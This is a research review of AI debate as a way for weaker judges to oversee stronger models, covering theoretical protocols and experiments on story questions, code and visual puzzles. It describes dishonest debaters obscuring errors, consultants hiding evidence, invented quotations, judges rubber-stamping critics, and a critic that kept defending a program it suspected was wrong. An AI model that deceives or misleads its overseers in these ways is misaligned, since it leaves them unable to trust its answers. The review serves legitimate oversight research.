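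The proposer can shorten the argument by writing it in the model's own larger steps and expanding only the one under dispute, but summarising this way allows obfuscation again. If an argument has 1,000 large steps and each expands into 1,000 small ones, the proposer writes 2,000 steps instead of a million. However, one of the large steps may be false without either debater being able to identify it, and then the critic can't tell the proposer which step to expand.

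### Estimating where the error might be

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) let the proposer summarise but no longer ask the critic to find the error. They call the proposer the prover and the critic the estimator.

1. The prover gives an answer, and the estimator states how likely it is.
2. The prover breaks the claim into subclaims, and the estimator assigns probabilities to them.
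3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right. The debate continues with that subclaim.
4. In the last round, the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true. The prover gains in proportion to the estimator's error if it named the right direction, and loses if it named the wrong one.

The prover can also earn a reward in earlier rounds by predicting that the estimator will be inconsistent. If the estimator gives a claim a 20% chance of being true and then gives high probabilities to subclaims that together establish it, the prover earns a reward for having said that 20% was too low.

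Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover picks one at random and says that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten the subclaim is true and the prover gains 0.1, and one time in ten it is false and the prover loses 0.9:

average gain = 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Obfuscation no longer helps a dishonest prover, because a prover that can't locate the error can't find anything wrong with the estimator's probabilities. If all ten subclaims are true and an honest prover can tell that they are, it can answer "too low" every time and gain 0.1 for each one.

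Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a suitable argument can win against any estimator. They also prove that for every dishonest prover, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward low with a comparable amount of computation. This second guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the protocol can reward the wrong side on a particular question. The estimator's strategy is also tailored to one prover, so training has to let the estimator adapt whenever the prover changes.

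A suitable argument has to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims have only a small effect on the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, where ρ (rho) measures how sensitive the argument is. If the conclusion requires all ten of its subclaims to be true, ρ is 10, because exactly one subclaim could be false, with each equally likely to be the false one. Each subclaim would then have only a 10% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion would certainly be false. If the conclusion requires support from only a majority of studies and two thirds support it, ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

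The stability requirement suits conclusions that rest on many pieces of evidence, but it rules out most long chains of deduction. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a proof checker could handle mathematical subclaims. If the prover has only unstable arguments for a true answer, it loses, because the protocol can't distinguish them from false ones. They consider this mistake safer than accepting a false answer. The method also takes a lot of computation. Their bound on the estimator's size includes a factor of 8 for every subclaim in a step, so ten subclaims multiply the bound by more than a billion.

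The original main theorem contained an error caused by the definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and are listed as authors on the July 2026 revision.

### How little the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) study how much of a debate the judge needs to see. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, they define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits (zeros or ones) that a judge must read, across the question and the transcript, to be sure of the right verdict.

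Suppose the answer comes from a circuit, a network of simple logical operations called gates, each of which combines two bits into one. The proposer writes down the output of every gate. The critic accepts the whole list or names one gate whose output is wrong. The judge reads the critic's choice, the gate's two input bits and its output bit. Naming one gate in a circuit of about a million takes 20 bits, so the judge reads 23 bits in total.

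The debaters can also do the judge's calculation. If deciding who won would take the judge many steps, the proposer writes those steps out too, and the critic names one that is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this method to prove that the judge needs to read at most a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. This holds for every problem in PSPACE, and for a slightly larger class in which the judge may also use fixed advice for each question length. If the answer depends on every bit of the question, the judge can't read many fewer bits than this.

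The result is a best-case estimate of the judge's workload, since it again assumes all-powerful debaters who can always find the error. It also counts bits, which are a poor measure of how long a person needs to understand a disputed step. A judge can check a logic gate by reading three bits, but may have to read an entire study to decide whether its methods are flawed.

### Rejecting fragile arguments

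In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), Li, Xun and Chen, with Jonah Brown-Cohen, returned to debaters with limited computing power. Their protocol covers the same stable arguments as the prover-estimator protocol but has simpler rules.

1. The proposer breaks the claim into subclaims and says whether each is true.
2. The critic calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the subclaims. If ρ is above an agreed limit, the proposer loses.
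3. Otherwise, the critic picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on the structure of the argument, and the proposer has to break that one down.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge checks the last subclaim.

Suppose a claim is true if most of 60 papers support it, and the proposer says that 40 do. If the claim is false, at most 30 papers support it, so the proposer is wrong about at least 10 of the 40. Even without knowing anything about the papers, a critic who picks one of the 40 at random has at least a one in four chance of picking a false subclaim. If the proposer says instead that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, one false subclaim could reverse the result. A random pick would then have only a one in 50 chance of finding it, so the critic rejects the argument as too sensitive.

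With three rounds of this kind, the critic exposes a false claim only by picking a false subclaim every time, which has a chance of at least 1 in 4³ = 64. Repeating the debate 300 times would expose the proposer more than 99% of the time. The full argument has 60³ = 216,000 claims at its lowest level. Doubly-efficient debate would need only one human judgment to settle it, but the debaters would have to write and examine all 216,000 claims. In the new protocol, the proposer states 180 subclaims per debate, or at most 54,000 in 300 debates, and the saving grows with the number of rounds.

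The guarantee holds for each question instead of on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other one does, which should make training more stable than in the prover-estimator protocol. The guarantee depends on the proposer being able to find an argument with low sensitivity and answer its subclaims correctly.

Li and colleagues call the protocol instance-optimal because no other can do substantially better on a given argument if human judgment is a black box, meaning that a protocol can ask for judgments but can't use any knowledge of how people make them. With *d* rounds, finding an error takes a number of judgments roughly proportional to ρᵈ, including those the critic only predicts. In the false argument about RSA-2048, ρ is 2 because "no factor in this range" requires both halves of the range to be free of factors. The debaters would have to check 2ᵈ candidates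 anyway, so the protocol can't usefully reduce the work.

The proof also assumes that the judge is always right about the last subclaim. If a judge wrongly rejected 1% of true subclaims, an honest proposer would lose at least one of 300 debates about 95% of the time. The protocol would have to tolerate a few losses and run more debates to tell honest proposers from dishonest ones. Even with these changes, it would fail if the judge's errors were systematic, for example if the judge rejected true subclaims because they sounded implausible. In 2023, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras listed as an open problem whether debate could still work with a judge who gives wrong answers to some subset of questions.

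## Debates about a text the judge cannot read

In the theory of debate, the judge checks one small claim, and the proofs assume that the judge gets it right. Between 2022 and 2024, several groups tested debate on a task fairly close to this. The debaters have read a story, the judge hasn't, and a program confirms that the sentences they quote are in the story.

### Stories and quotations

The questions come from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. To find hard questions, its creators gave some readers 45 seconds with the text and others as long as they liked. Most of the debate experiments use questions that the majority of hurried readers got wrong and careful readers got right. The experimenters keep two of the four answers, the correct one and a tempting wrong one.

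Because the stories are fiction, general knowledge is little help to the judge, and neither answer has much of a head start in plausibility.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) includes a question about the main concern of an alien spaceship with people trapped aboard. The correct answer is to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer is to deliver them unharmed to the bounty hunters pursuing them. Both sides quoted the ship's remark that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The writer defending the wrong answer added that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed. A rebuttal quoted the ship's statement that its masters only want to question and examine the passengers.

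A fluent debater can make the bounty hunters sound likely but can't change what the ship said, so the judge can ignore the prose and check whether the quoted words support the claim. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, a program checked whether each quotation exactly matched text in the story, ignoring punctuation and capital letters. It marked each quotation as verified or unverified, and the judge was instructed to trust only the verified ones.

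The program confirms only that the quoted words appear in the story. The character speaking may be lying, or the next sentence may reverse the meaning. Quotations also can't prove that something is missing from the story. For example, the writer defending the correct answer said that the story never mentions bounty hunters. An opponent could refute this with a single quotation, so an opponent's failure to produce one is evidence that the writer was right. A lone consultant has no opponent, so the judge can't tell whether contrary evidence doesn't exist or the consultant is hiding it.

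### Two failures with short debates

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) reported the first experiment. Fourteen freelance writers argued for right and wrong answers to questions about a story. Each argument was up to 500 characters long and came with one to three excerpts from the story. Then 194 people recruited online had 90 seconds to read the arguments and choose an answer, and they could also look at the whole story in that time.

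On about half the questions, the wrong answer had tempted both hurried and careful readers. Accuracy on these was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with the excerpts added, and 71.7% with both the excerpts and the arguments added. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions, so the excerpts helped but adding the arguments did not. People were also about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose an answer for every ten extra words in its argument, although arguments for right and wrong answers were about equally long.

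Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments had failed because neither side answered the other. For the two-turn experiment, they hired writers to rebut the existing arguments and kept the 16 better-performing judges from a trial of 32. The judges had up to five minutes for each judgment and could abstain. They were right 74.8% of the time with the story and excerpts, 72.8% after also reading the arguments, and 72.2% after the rebuttals. None of these differences was statistically significant.

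Poor writing probably wasn't the cause, because raters who had read the stories gave the arguments and rebuttals an average of more than 7 out of 10. Some judges may have misunderstood the task. In a survey after the trial round, several said they avoided abstaining, some because they thought the goal was to pick the answer that *sounded* more correct. Parrish and colleagues then reminded the judges that abstaining was far better than being wrong and changed the payments to match. After these changes, judges gave wrong answers about 13 to 14% of the time whether or not they saw arguments.

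### Skilled human debaters

Julian Michael, a computer scientist at New York University, told Quanta Magazine that the general difficulty is supervising a system on a task that the supervisor can't do. The judges in the 2022 experiments could do part of the task by searching the story. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) did not let the judge read the story, and they recruited better debaters.

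Their 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges, included 12 undergraduates from the university's debate team. Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of verified quotation, so a round revealed at most about 1.8% of an average story. After every round, the judge stated a probability for each answer and either stopped or continued. The judge's score was

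score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the final probability on the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stops with 80% on the correct answer scores log₂(0.8) = −0.32, before any penalty for earlier rounds. Another round would have to raise that probability to about 83% to be worth its cost. The rule rewards judges for reporting what they really believe and for stopping when they expect to learn little more.

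Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. A consultant could write and quote twice as much per turn as a debater, so debates did not allow more text per round. Debates were 68% as long as consultancies and used 61% as much quoted text. Michael and colleagues had no separate direct-judging condition, but judges began 91% of the debates by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%, which suggests that they would have been close to guessing without the debate.

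Judges made mistakes for different reasons in debate and consultancy. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In a third of them, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing sides, so neither debater could respond to the judge's final reasoning. In consultancy, 52% of the mistakes came from a consultant obscuring the relevant evidence. Michael and colleagues infer that more skilled debaters would make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate.

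The paper found no difference between debate and consultancy when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. It suggests that GPT-4 wasn't yet good enough at arguing or deceiving, or that the prompts didn't bring out its abilities.

### Model debaters

Khan and colleagues had more success with GPT-4-Turbo, a later version of the model. They used 47 questions for the main comparison. They recruited 30 people as judges and kept 21 after a test phase, who gave 953 verdicts on debates and consultancies.

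| What the judge had | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 92.5% | not tested |

The human figure of 60% comes from a separate test with 24 other questions and 480 verdicts, so it is only roughly comparable. Khan and colleagues cite a figure of 89% for people who can read the whole story, but it comes from QuALITY's creators and a less strictly filtered set of questions. Debate also beat both baselines in a larger test with 400 questions and only model judges, and its advantage was larger with more capable judges.

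It isn't clear why GPT-4 debaters had not helped in the earlier study. Khan and colleagues generated 16 versions of each argument and used the most persuasive, but this can't fully explain the difference. Debate already beat consultancy in their first trial with human judges, which used an older version of GPT-4 and one attempt per argument.

Human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters between rounds, and model judges did worse when they could. This is surprising, because questions should let a judge direct the debate towards whatever is still unclear.

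### Why more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate

Khan and colleagues measure persuasiveness by how often a debater wins. Some answers are easier to defend, so two debaters argue each question twice, swapping answers, and the researchers average the results. To compare many debaters at once, they convert the win rates into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. If two debaters have ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, the first should win with probability

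1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400))

Claude 2.1 with one attempt per argument has a rating of 0 by definition, and GPT-4-Turbo with 16 attempts was rated 141. The formula predicts that GPT-4-Turbo will win about 69% of their debates.

Improving these ratings doesn't require knowing the correct answers. A second model that hadn't read the story estimated how likely a judge was to side with each of the 16 versions of an argument, and the debater used the version with the highest estimate.

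Selecting more persuasive arguments may not help the judge. When two copies of a model debate, the judge's accuracy is the win rate of the copy defending the correct answer. If selection makes both copies more persuasive by the same amount, accuracy stays the same. It rises only if selection helps the correct side more.

Khan and colleagues therefore gave each of 20 debaters separate Elo ratings for defending correct and incorrect answers. Debaters were rated higher when defending correct answers, and this gap was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. Under the Elo formula, the correct side is expected to win 64% of debates when its rating is 100 points higher and 76% when it is 200 points higher. On a separate set of questions, judges were more accurate with the more persuasive debaters.

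The quotations probably explain much of this. A debater defending the truth usually has better evidence available, and more attempts give it a better chance of finding some. Stronger debaters used longer quotations and more verified ones, and they invented quotations less often than weaker debaters did.

More persuasive consultants, by contrast, made the judge less accurate. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained to be honest already defend correct answers well, so selection mostly improves their defence of wrong ones. A consultant has no opponent to counter that improved defence by supplying the missing quotations.

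The result depends partly on which model selects the arguments. GPT-4-Turbo both selected the arguments and judged the debates for this result. When a different version of GPT-4 selected them, accuracy was lower and its link with persuasiveness was weaker. However, accuracy still rose with persuasiveness when Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5 judged debates that used GPT-4-Turbo's selections. Choosing the best of 16 attempts is also a milder form of optimisation than training debaters to win, which Anthropic's researchers tried on QuALITY.

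### Biases in the model judges

Khan and colleagues added the controls for length and position because they had measured biases related to both. In a tournament between debaters aiming for 100, 200 or 300 words per argument, those writing longer arguments earned higher ratings. The researchers then asked for 100 words and discarded any argument outside the range of 70 to 150. Without this control, a method that merely made arguments longer could have looked like an improvement in debating.

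Position bias was largest in GPT-3.5. GPT-4-Turbo had less, but it was sometimes more than 98% confident in a verdict that reversed when the answers were swapped. Judging every debate in both orders doubles the number of judgements, and Kenton and colleagues found that it didn't change average accuracy, so they consider it enough to randomise which answer comes first.

Model judges were also overconfident, whereas human judges of debates were somewhat underconfident. Model judges sometimes believed unverified quotations despite their instructions, and a judge who accepts invented quotations loses the main protection the experiment provides. Khan and colleagues rewrote the prompt to reduce this error.

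### Tasks with nothing hidden

Hiding the story weakens the judge artificially, since the judge may be as capable as the debaters but has less information. Khan and colleagues had tried other setups before settling on QuALITY. When GPT-4 served as both debater and judge, debate did worse than the best way of asking GPT-4 directly on nine of ten standard benchmarks. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. GPT-4 debaters also did not improve the answers of a weaker judge, Claude 2.

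Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, ran a broader comparison on nine tasks of 128 questions each. Three tasks had a text hidden from the judge: yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles, graduate-level science questions for which only the debaters saw an expert's explanation, and QuALITY. The judge saw everything the debaters did in five others, which covered exam questions, common misconceptions, formal logic, graduate-level science without the explanation, and mathematical word problems whose two candidate answers were computer programs. The ninth task used questions about images, which the judge and debaters both saw. The debaters and consultants were all Gemini Pro 1.5.

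Debate beat consultancy on all the tasks, though the evidence is less certain for images, where the paper reports a significant difference in its main text but not in its appendix. On the hidden-text tasks, debate also beat direct judging for every judge except Gemma7B, the weakest. But every judge, including Gemma7B, did best when it could read the text itself.

Debate lost most of its advantage over direct judging when the judge could see the whole problem. The table covers the five tasks of this kind that have no images.

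| Judge | Debate compared with direct judging |
|---|---|
| Gemma7B | less accurate |
| GPT-3.5 | more accurate (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | no significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | less accurate |

A p-value of 0.037 means that a difference this large would occur about 4% of the time if debate had no effect. One such result isn't strong evidence among five comparisons, four for the judges in the table and one for images, which also showed no significant difference (p = 0.11). Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the most informative judges, because Gemma7B may have been too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini Pro 1.5 was the same model as the debaters. They conclude that debate brought little or no benefit on these tasks. In 2026, Elasky and colleagues returned to problems the judge can see, using a different form of debate.

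Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates on the logic task in which the judge, Gemini Pro 1.5, had picked the wrong answer. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error. The losing debater had often pointed out the real flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge failed to act on it.

The judge's mistakes on questions about common misconceptions were more varied. In 6 of the 12 debates examined, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose the interpretation that suited its answer. Only one mistake was a logical error.

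Asking judges to reason in writing didn't help and often lowered their accuracy, although it had helped a lot on syllogisms. Kenton and colleagues suspect that weaker judges followed their own reasoning instead of the debaters' better reasoning. They also suggest that some training as a judge might help, since developers train models to answer questions directly but seldom to judge debates.

More persuasive debaters improved accuracy on the hidden-text tasks, but there was no clear trend on tasks where the judge could see the problem and so depended less on what the debaters chose to reveal.

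### Letting the consultant choose a side

One objection to the comparison with consultancy is that the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. An ordinary assistant would usually argue for the answer it thinks is right, so debate may beat consultancy mainly because the experimenters made consultancy so unreliable.

Michael and colleagues chose this baseline to represent a worst case of training on human approval, in which a model learns to sound truthful to people who can't check its answers. The baseline is therefore a reasonable test of protection against a misleading adviser, but a poor estimate of what people would lose by relying on one adviser instead of a debate.

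Kenton and colleagues tested the objection with open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it prefers. The idea came from a 2024 post by Fabien Roger. Suppose a consultant would choose correctly on 90% of questions and the judge always believes it. The judge would score 90% in open consultancy and 50% when the consultant is assigned an answer, without assessing any arguments. For a fair comparison, Kenton and colleagues compared open consultancy with open debate, in which one debater also chooses its side.

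Debate's lead in overall accuracy disappeared. Open consultancy was more accurate than open debate on the hidden-text tasks and about as accurate on the others. But judges made different kinds of mistakes in the two settings. They believed consultants about equally often whether the consultant had chosen the right or the wrong answer. Compared with open consultancy, judges in open debate were somewhat less accurate when the first debater had chosen correctly and much more accurate when it had chosen wrongly.

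Which method is better then depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose that in consultancy a judge accepts 95% of the model's correct answers and rejects 20% of its wrong ones, while in debate the figures are 88% and 60%. If the model is right on 90 questions out of 100, the judge's expected scores are

consultancy: 0.95 × 90 + 0.20 × 10 = 87.5

debate: 0.88 × 90 + 0.60 × 10 = 85.2

If the model is right on only 60, the scores become 65.0 for consultancy and 76.8 for debate. With these invented figures, debate scores higher whenever the model is right less than about 85% of the time. Even with a more accurate model, debate could be preferable for training, because a judge who accepts the model's mistakes rewards it for them.

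This test only partly answers the objection. Kenton and colleagues took existing transcripts and kept those in which the assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly. They didn't run new consultancies or debates in which a model chose its side. In open debate, the second debater still has to oppose an answer it may agree with. Models trained to be honest can be poor at this, and Khan and colleagues found that such models often conceded when defending a wrong answer. A concession makes the judge's task easy and inflates accuracy. Khan and colleagues recommend QuALITY partly because concessions are rarer there, since a long story usually contains something to quote for either side.

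### Evidence without arguments

Khan and colleagues tested whether removing the arguments from a debate lowers the judge's accuracy, as it should if debate improves the judge's assessment of arguments. GPT-4-Turbo served as debater and judge, and debaters could submit only arguments, only quotations, or both. The judge was least accurate with arguments alone and most accurate with quotations alone. Adding arguments to the quotations helped the side defending the wrong answer. There was a hint of the same pattern in the 2022 experiments, where human judges did slightly better with the excerpts alone than with excerpts and arguments.

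Model judges in Khan and colleagues' experiments were most accurate after one or two rounds, and weaker judges became less accurate as the debate went on. Kenton and colleagues take this to mean that the opening statements may already contain enough to answer most questions, leaving little for rebuttals to add.

Human judges relied on quotations too. Of the 16 who answered a survey during Khan and colleagues' trials, 13 said quotations mostly decided their verdicts. In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the debater defending the correct answer had quoted the wrong passages, which was the most common cause of error.

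A substantial part of the improvement on QuALITY therefore comes from getting evidence to a judge who lacks it. The opponent contributes to this, because each side has a reason to quote what the other leaves out. Debaters also argue through their choice of quotations, and the judge has to decide what each quotation proves. But that is usually easier than seeing the flaw in a long argument, which the judge on the logic task often failed to do even after a debater had pointed it out.

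The experiment is also a weak test of whether judges resist plausible falsehoods. Intuition misled human judges in only 5% of the debates they got wrong, but the debates were about invented worlds, so the judges had few beliefs that could mislead them.

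## A critic for code and logic puzzles

A judge who can't read a story needs someone to quote it, but Kenton and colleagues found little or no benefit from debate when the judge could see the whole problem. In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues tried again with programming problems and visual puzzles. Their critic could agree with the proposer's answer if it found it correct.

### The debate and its baselines

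1. The proposer writes an answer to the problem.
2. The critic, a copy of the same model, checks the answer, agrees or disagrees with it, and gives its reasons.
3. The proposer and critic exchange two rounds of speeches. Neither may change position.
4. The judge, a weaker model, reads the problem, the answer and the exchange, and labels the answer correct or incorrect.

The main baseline is open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own answer unopposed. The experimenters also tested having the judge assess the proposer's answer directly, and a short debate without the speeches in step 3.

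The 976 programming problems come from CodeContests+, a collection of competition problems, and a program counts as correct if it passes a set of hidden tests. The 120 puzzles come from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. An answer counts as correct only if every cell is right.

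| Task | Debater | Judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% |

### Why accuracy would mislead

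Qwen3.5-122B solves about 737 of every 1,000 programming problems. A judge who accepted every one of its answers would be 73.7% accurate without having judged anything. Elasky and colleagues therefore report macro-F1, which gives the labels "correct" and "incorrect" equal weight. If a judge uses a label rightly *h* times and makes *e* mistakes of both kinds in total, the F1 score for that label is

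F1 = 2*h* / (2*h* + *e*)

Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. The judge that accepts everything scores 0.85 on "correct" and 0 on "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is 0.42.

In consultancy, the real judge accepted about 160 of the 263 wrong answers and rejected 35 right ones. It used "correct" rightly 702 times and "incorrect" rightly 103 times, and made 195 mistakes:

F1 for "correct" = 1,404 / (1,404 + 195) = 0.88

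F1 for "incorrect" = 206 / (206 + 195) = 0.51

Without a critic, the average is 0.70, and accuracy is 80.5% even though the judge accepted three in five wrong answers. With a critic, the judge accepted only 87 wrong answers and rejected 34 right ones, which raises the average to 0.83 and accuracy to 87.9%.

Macro-F1 also has a weakness, since a judge can score higher by rejecting more answers, even at random. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the experiment, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) answer a commenter who raised this by calculating the scores of judges who guess at random but accept as many answers as the real judges did. These random judges scored 0.498 in debate and 0.487 in consultancy, so the effect explains about 1 point of the 14-point gain. Accuracy also rose significantly in every pairing where the paper reports a gain.

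### Three gains and two failures

The table gives the judge's macro-F1 in each format. "One critique" is the short debate.

| Debater and judge | Direct judging | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
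| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points in the first three pairings. In the other two, the difference was not significant, though the experiment could have missed a gain smaller than about 3 to 5 points.

The gain for the larger Qwen pair depends on how the judge is prompted. The original prompt included instructions to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through an example independently. When Elasky and colleagues removed these and similar instructions, the consultancy score rose from 0.692 to 0.774 while the debate score barely changed, and the gain shrank to 7.3 points. About half of the original gain therefore came from a prompt that lowered the consultancy score. They did not repeat this test on the puzzles, so the gains there could be inflated too.

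They also replaced the judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters. The gain fell to 3.3 points with the original prompt and to a non-significant 1.9 with the simpler one. The debate score stayed between 0.833 and 0.847 in all four combinations of judge and prompt, so the critic mostly compensated for the weaker original judge.

Most of the improvement over consultancy came from accepting fewer wrong answers. As a share of all answers, these false positives fell from 16.0% to 8.7% for the larger Qwen pair, from 18.3% to 8.3% for Gemini and from 27.7% to 18.5% for Opus. Wrongly rejected answers stayed rare. This is useful for training, where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

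The comparison with direct judging is different for Opus 4.5. Judging alone, it wrongly rejected 21.0% of all answers and wrongly accepted 16.0%. After a debate, it wrongly rejected 0.8% and wrongly accepted 18.5%. Most of its improvement came from accepting right answers that it would otherwise have rejected. A consultant's explanation also helped it recognise right answers but made it accept many more wrong ones. The critic reversed most of that increase.

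### A better critic and a judge who checks

Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, which could explain why a critic helps. The stronger model in each pair solved 60 to 74% of the problems but judged 76 to 91% of the answers correctly. But this advantage existed in all five pairings, including the two where debate failed.

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions instead. The critic must classify answers better than the judge does when it sees only the answer, and the judge must verify the critic's statement rather than accept and summarise it.

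The critics' own macro-F1 scores, calculated from the published error rates, are about 0.90 for Gemini, 0.74 for Opus and 0.86 for the larger Qwen model, which is 12 to 20 points higher than the judges scored alone. In the smaller Qwen pair, the critic scored less than 1 point higher than the judge. The gpt-oss critic scored about 6 points lower than its judge because it agreed with wrong answers more often than the judge accepted them alone.

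The researchers had Claude Opus read samples of verdicts and record whether the judge had done its own checking, such as tracing the code or constructing a counterexample. In the three successful pairings, judges did so in 78 to 100% of their correct verdicts, with or without a critic. The other two judges checked less when a critic was present.

| Judge | Consultancy | Direct judging | Full debate | One critique |
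|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 82% | 67% | 31% | 16% |
| Qwen3-4B | 67% | 61% | 53% | 25% |

No person checked the reviewer's labels, and one of the judges it reviewed was from its own model family. But a reviewer that was equally lenient or strict in every format would not produce a fall from 82% to 16%.

### A counterexample for a faulty program

One programming problem asks for a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*. A node's subtree consists of the node and everything below it. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, which occurs when all the other nodes hang directly from the root, so that the root's subtree has *n* nodes and each of the others has 1. The proposer's program rejected totals below *n* but accepted impossible totals from *n* to 2*n* − 2.

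In direct judging, Qwen3.5-35B retraced the examples in the problem statement, added a trivial case and accepted the program. After the debate, it tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, which proves the program wrong. No tree has these values, because the minimum total is 5, but the program answers "Yes" and prints a tree with a total of 5.

Elasky and colleagues present this as a critic supplying a lower bound and a judge verifying it, but in their published transcript the critic agreed that the program was correct. In the reasoning recorded with its first speech, the critic works out the bound of 2*n* − 1, suspects that the program fails on a small input, and decides to keep defending its position because its instructions require it. The judge may have got the idea from that reasoning or from the critic's faulty check of another input, which the verdict mentions. A judge that trusted the critic's conclusion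 would have accepted the program.

Their example of a successful puzzle debate is similar. The critic found that the proposer had copied the input grid into a second corner of the output, but treated this as possibly correct and agreed with the answer. The judge rejected the answer because the input appeared only once in each training example.

The paper's example of a judge relying on testimony also differs from its transcript. In the transcript, the critic objects that a program fails on the input 0, but the objection applies to a simpler program that nobody submitted. The gpt-oss judge correctly says so and cites a special case in the submitted code. According to the paper, the objection was valid and the judge invented the special case to dismiss it.

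The program was wrong for another reason. It should print the smallest number of grid points that, when blocked, seal off a disc of radius *n*. For *n* = 4 it prints 16, but the correct answer is 20. The critic had accepted the program's formula as correct. The judge checked five inputs, not including 4. For *n* = 10, where the problem statement gives no answer, it computed the "expected" result with the formula it was testing.

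These cases show why it matters that a judge checks for itself, and how a check can fail to test anything. None of them shows a judge confirming or ignoring a correct objection that the critic pressed, so the argument for the two conditions depends on the aggregate figures.

### Checking or copying

The judge may have added little in the successful pairings, where its score after a debate was within about 3 points of the critic's own. Using the critic's "agree" or "disagree" as the label, without a judge, would have done about equally well.

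Elasky and colleagues later found that the judge's recall (the share of cases of a given kind that it labelled correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong, with Qwen3.5-35B as the judge. Cases that mislead the critic are probably harder for the judge too, which would explain part of the drop. But the researchers conclude that the judge is "likely just rubber stamping", even though its prompt told it to check both sides. This is hard to reconcile with the same judge's verification rate of 97 to 98% in debates. Perhaps the judge does check, but tends to reach the same conclusion as the critic.

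Copying a good critic does no harm in this experiment, because the critic gains nothing by misleading the judge. Its prompt describes the exchange as a collaborative review that both participants can win. A commenter on the post who had worked on adversarial debate said it "just sounds like a scaffolded grader" and that supervision research needs to test debaters with opposing interests. The researchers accept that their format isn't adversarial and plan to train models in both kinds of debate. Until then, the results are little evidence of whether a judge could resist a critic that had learned to win.

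### One critique instead of a loop

In the three successful pairings, the judge reached the same verdict with one critique as with a full debate on 94 to 99% of answers, and the scores did not differ significantly. The critic's opening assessment therefore provided nearly all of the benefit. A single critique also used fewer tokens, about 31,000 per problem for the larger Qwen pair, compared with about 60,000 for a full debate.

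Rebuttals changed more verdicts for Qwen3-4B, the weakest judge. They turned 104 rejections into acceptances and 28 acceptances into rejections, but the judge's error rate hardly changed.

The format leaves little to rebut. Critics agreed with 68 to 82% of the answers, depending on the pairing, so in most debates both models defended the same position. Even when a critic found a flaw later, as in the debate about the tree, it could not change sides. Letting critics revise their position would better test whether a second round is useful.

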